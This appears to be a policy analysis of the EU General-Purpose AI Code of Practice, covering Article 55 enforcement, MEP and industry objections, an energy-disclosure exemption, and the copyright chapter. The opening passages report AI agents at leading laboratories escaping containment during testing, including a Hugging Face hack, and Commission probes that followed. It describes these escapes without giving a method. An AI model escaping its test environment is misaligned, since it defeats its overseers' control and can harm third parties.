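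This makes sense as a policy, but it fits the wording of the exemption badly. The exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, and harm to somebody in the EU does not change that. The Act does withhold the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but an agent's accidental escape onto the internet hardly counts as such testing, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

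Article 55 itself gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the regulator had no authority over anything that happens before release. A company could answer that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and then covers risks from that model's development. Even on that reading, the Commission could examine how a company handled risks while developing a model that it later released. The exemption would not cover a model already on the EU market, even if the company was still testing it.

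*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) separately treats the exceptions for scientific research and for product-oriented research. The dispute over the escaped agents mainly concerns product-oriented research, since the laboratories were testing models during commercial development.

The code's safety and security commitments cover a model's entire lifecycle, so a signatory could break one during a test that the Act does not cover. The Commission can fine companies for infringing the Act but not for breaking the code alone, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. But a signatory that hadn't followed the code would lose its easiest way of showing that it had complied with the Act.

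Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said proceedings could open that month or slip to January. They also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to the Article 55 argument. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

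### How well do signatories follow the safety chapter?

There is little public evidence, because only the AI Office sees the full frameworks and Model Reports.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison relies on published documents. It covers OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May 2025, which both predate the final code, and a Google DeepMind framework from September. The two older documents can show how close company practice already was to the code, but not what signing changed. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly compares what developers reported about their tests of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the code's requirement to draw out a model's full abilities. Both comparisons may miss work that companies did not report, and companies may have done the reported work less well than their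 reports suggest.

The escapes are more direct evidence, though they do not prove a breach, because a company can follow the code and still have an accident. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. But three leading signatories had containment failures within a few months, which makes it hard to believe that they secured their tests adequately. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

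In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office has limited capacity to do this. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before it gained its enforcement powers, according to Agence Europe.

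## What critics objected to, and the answers they received

Most of the complaints in July 2025 were about the code. Few people objected to the finding that it was adequate, which under Article 56 depends only on whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code can meet that test even if it is disappointing or goes beyond what the law requires. The most precise objection to the finding came from one member of the European Parliament (MEP) and concerned electricity use.

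### The lawmakers' letter

On 9 July 2025, the day before the code came out, a cross-party group of MEPs sent the Commission written questions about it. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, as well as Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. They objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk, according to Bertuzzi's *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (2025). Voss said the group still felt the code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty, as Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

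The published text only partly supports this objection. The third draft, from March 2025, had a separate commitment to public transparency about systemic risk. The final version moved this into the commitment on documentation, and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The drafters kept the provision but made it less prominent, and each company makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

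The copyright chapter did lose its public disclosure commitments, but earlier than the MEPs' wording suggests. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, traces the change in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Drafts from before March would have required signatories to publish information about their copyright policy and how they respect opt-outs. The third draft only encouraged them to publish a summary of the policy, and had them deal with rightsholders individually. The final text kept that approach.

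The third draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Parliament's four majority groups complained in late March that the drafters were watering down the rules in favour of large technology companies, Eunews reported. The final text is stronger because it requires companies to at least consider these risks. A company can then set them aside under certain conditions, but these follow the Act's own definition of systemic risk, so it is hard to argue that the drafters invented them.

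The complaint that the code weakened risk assessment is harder to settle. The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen to ten between March and July, partly because the drafters merged some of them, and the final text has less detail on risk frameworks. Whether these changes weakened the duties or only shortened the text depends on how the AI Office interprets the final version.

None of these changes makes the code legally inadequate, because Articles 53 and 55 require providers to publish only one document, the summary of training content. The MEPs had good reasons to want more public information, but the Act did not give them a right to it.

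Benifei and McNamara soon came to support the code. In mid-July, as co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, they welcomed it and urged every provider to sign and implement it in full, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). Benifei told Andrews's publication that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said that model providers had won "important concessions" and therefore had no excuse not to uphold the code.

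### Civil-society groups disagreed with each other

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting on 2 April 2025, citing a lack of guarantees on the right to information and the "exorbitant weight of industry", Eunews reported. In *EWC and European Human and Civil Rights Organisations urge Commissioner Virkkunen*, the European Writers' Council and its allies asked the Commission to restore public transparency after a Commission presentation on the changes alarmed them.

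Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, welcomed the outcome in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, praising the wider range of systemic risks, the external evaluations, the incident reporting and the standard form for documenting models. It was partly praising its own proposals, since it had contributed to all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final text.

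Partnership on AI still wanted more from the next version, including guidance on what companies should publish and when. It also asked for "robust safe harbor provisions" to protect outside evaluators from legal action over their testing. These requests overlap with the MEPs' complaint. Both supporters and critics thought the public would learn too little about the most capable models, and they disagreed mainly on whether the code was worth having anyway.

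### The missing energy figures

On 29 July 2025, three days before the finding, Lagodinsky wrote to Virkkunen that a late change to the code let companies avoid disclosing how much energy their models use. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to fix this in its adequacy assessment, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025).

Article 53 requires a provider's technical documentation to include the model's energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can base it on the computing resources it used, as Germany's network regulator explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The code's documentation form also asks for energy figures, but exempts companies that lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider", as quoted by the Green Software Foundation, which works on reducing emissions from software.

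Suppose a company rents chips from a cloud provider that won't disclose its electricity use. The company knows that training took 10 million chip-hours and that the chip's published maximum power is 0.7 kilowatts, so it can multiply the two and report about 7 gigawatt-hours. This estimate is crude and ignores cooling, but it is the kind of fallback the Act provides for. If the exemption excuses this company from giving any figure, the code requires less than Article 53 does. The exemption is easier to defend if it applies only when a company can't make even a rough estimate. That should be rare, since a company that trained a model will normally know how much computing it used.

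The Commission replied that its role was only to decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky took the matter to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to respond on the energy rules and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual elements of the code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

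The Commission's reply is only partly convincing. Article 56 lets it assess a code written by others, but not rewrite it. But to judge whether a code covers the obligations in two articles, the Commission has to check them one by one. It did some of this in its Opinion, and could have added that the energy exemption does not release anyone from the duty to estimate energy use.

A finding of adequacy cannot change Article 53, so a signatory that uses the exemption must still provide the estimate if it can make one. But the AI Office has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and a company that claims the exemption still complies with the code.

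Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. Approving the text unchanged would not have solved the problem, because it would also have approved the exemption. Lawmakers abolished this approval power in July 2026, while the inquiry was still open. Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

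### Meta, xAI and CCIA Europe

Companies complained that the code was too demanding. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign. He objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). He also cited a petition in which about 40 large businesses called for a pause in implementing the Act, and warned that the code would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe.

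Kaplan names no provision in the quoted statement, so nobody can check it against the Act line by line. According to the code, it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", a phrase quoted by Paul, Weiss. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the code could add burdens despite this wording.

Kaplan has a better case on uncertainty. Under the safety chapter's own terms, signatories must interpret it in light of its aim of managing systemic risk, because AI develops so fast. A company therefore can't assume that literal compliance will always be enough. The European Commission later published a long interpretation of one commitment because parts of it needed clarifying. But Meta did not escape the uncertainty by refusing to sign, since Article 55 is vaguer than the code.

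Giulio Uras, a lawyer at the Italian firm ADVANT Nctm, told Jackson that the code's voluntary nature was itself a problem because it "delays legal certainty" and leads companies to adopt different compliance strategies. His criticism conflicts with Kaplan's, since a binding code would have provided more certainty but been even less welcome to Meta.

xAI objected to the code's other two chapters when it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. It said that they contained requirements harmful to innovation, and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. xAI's choice weakens the claim that the safety chapter is unworkable, since a company with little fondness for EU regulation accepted the longest and most demanding part.

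CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents large technology companies, called the safety measures "overly prescriptive" in *AI Act* (2025), published on the day the code came out. The association named four sets of provisions that it considered disproportionate or outside the Act's remit.

| Provision | What the Act requires | How far the objection holds |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluations | Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing. | Largely right that the code is stricter, although it allows exceptions |
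| Handling of copyright complaints | Article 53 requires a policy to comply with copyright law and does not mention complaints. | Partly right: a channel for complaints is a normal part of such a policy, but the Act does not demand one |
| Rules for search engines | Article 53 does not mention search engines. | Partly right: the code tries to stop websites that opt out of AI training from losing their place in search results, which supports the duty to respect opt-outs |
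| Process for developing new opt-outs | Article 53 expressly requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs. | Wrong on scope, but right that the process is vague |

The external evaluations are the association's strongest example. The Commission could reply that the code describes only one way to comply, and that a company can use an internal team if it shows the result is as good. This answer is legally sound but less satisfying in practice, because the code is also the natural standard for judging companies that have not signed it.

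CCIA Europe concluded that signatories are still at a disadvantage to non-signatories. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed anyway, presumably because they thought the benefits outweighed the extra work, or that refusing would do them more political harm.

The industry had more success with its complaint about timing. CCIA Europe objected that the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on who counts as a GPAI provider, three weeks before the deadline. The guidelines appeared eight days later. The Commission refused to pause the Act's deadlines but was willing to discuss when companies should implement the code, and suggested the end of 2025, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. Signatories also had a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so companies got much of the time they wanted without a formal delay.

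### The copyright dispute

Rightsholders and AI companies both disliked the copyright chapter. Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, according to STM (2025), an association of scientific publishers. Rightsholders wanted strict technical measures, while AI companies wanted room to choose their own.

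Much of the argument was about robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. Marcelin and Apraxine note that it was not designed for copyright opt-outs and that rightsholders find it too limited. For example, a musician whose songs are on a streaming platform can't use it to opt out, because the platform controls the file. But rightsholders had not agreed on a replacement, and at least six other standards were available.

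During the drafting, the chair responsible for copyright argued that robots.txt was the only international standard, so the code could require only "best efforts" on other machine-readable opt-outs. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders opposed this, and the drafters gave way. Signatories now commit to "identify and comply with" other suitable machine-readable opt-outs in addition to robots.txt.

This was an improvement for rightsholders, but it comes with conditions. Either a standards organisation must have adopted the opt-out method, or the method must be state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions that include AI companies. Those companies therefore have a say in which opt-outs they must respect. Until the parties agree or a standards organisation adopts the method, rightsholders may be no better off than before.

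Rightsholders did not secure checks on datasets that a company obtains from others. The third draft required some, but the drafters deleted them after criticism from all sides. The deletion arguably leaves a gap in the code's coverage of Article 53. A company could follow the code's rules for its own crawlers and still train on a dataset whose compiler ignored every opt-out. Its copyright policy would satisfy the code on this point but might not satisfy the Act, which makes no exception for data gathered by someone else.

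COMMUNIA and the rightsholders disagreed about how the code should treat model output. An early draft would have required measures in finished AI products to prevent output that resembled protected works. COMMUNIA feared that companies would need automatic filters, which it saw as a risk to fundamental rights. In the second draft, the drafters removed that requirement and focused on the models themselves. The third draft addressed "memorisation", where a model reproduces parts of its training data, but the drafters then dropped the term because it has no legal definition. Under the final text, signatories use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content "in an infringing manner".

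That wording is a sensible compromise. It covers only infringing reproduction, so it leaves room for lawful uses such as quotation. Open-source developers need only warn users against infringing uses in the documentation, because banning those uses in their licences would conflict with the licences themselves. The drawback is that companies have to build a technical safeguard around a legal question that courts often find difficult.

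The French Senate raised concerns about copyright and transparency. The European Commission replied that it had passed these concerns to the experts writing the code before they finished it. It said the copyright measures were preventive and therefore generally had to be proportionate. The code leaves the right to sue intact, but that right does little for an author who wants to stop training before it happens.

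### Who saw the text, and how much time they had

In their letter, the MEPs also objected to the process, asking how the Commission could reconcile due process with leaving Parliament out of such significant changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft", as quoted by Andrews.

The MEPs did not present proof that providers saw the text before Parliament did. If the claim is true, the Commission has a legal defence. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, gives civil society and other groups a supporting role, and does not mention Parliament. Providers also have to carry out the measures, so it makes sense to ask them whether the text would work. Neither point explains why Parliament could not have received the same document on the same day. In its letter to the French Senate, the Commission defended the code as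 a compromise shaped by more than a thousand participants. That defence does not address early access.

In June 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Independent experts wrote the text, which limited the consultancies' direct influence, but whoever organises and summarises hundreds of comments can still influence what the writers notice. Virkkunen's description of the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" probably did not reassure these critics.

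Only three weeks passed between the code's publication and the finding, which raises a separate problem about how its adequacy was judged. The AI Office's officials were already familiar with the code because they had followed the drafting from the start, but this also meant that the Commission was assessing a text whose production it had overseen. The Board was the outside check, but its members had just as little time with the final version.

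The rush left little time to fix the energy exemption. Lagodinsky's letter reached the Commission three days before the duties began to apply, when even a small correction would have meant going back to the drafters or missing that date. The Commission could still have found the code adequate except on that point and asked for a correction in the next revision.
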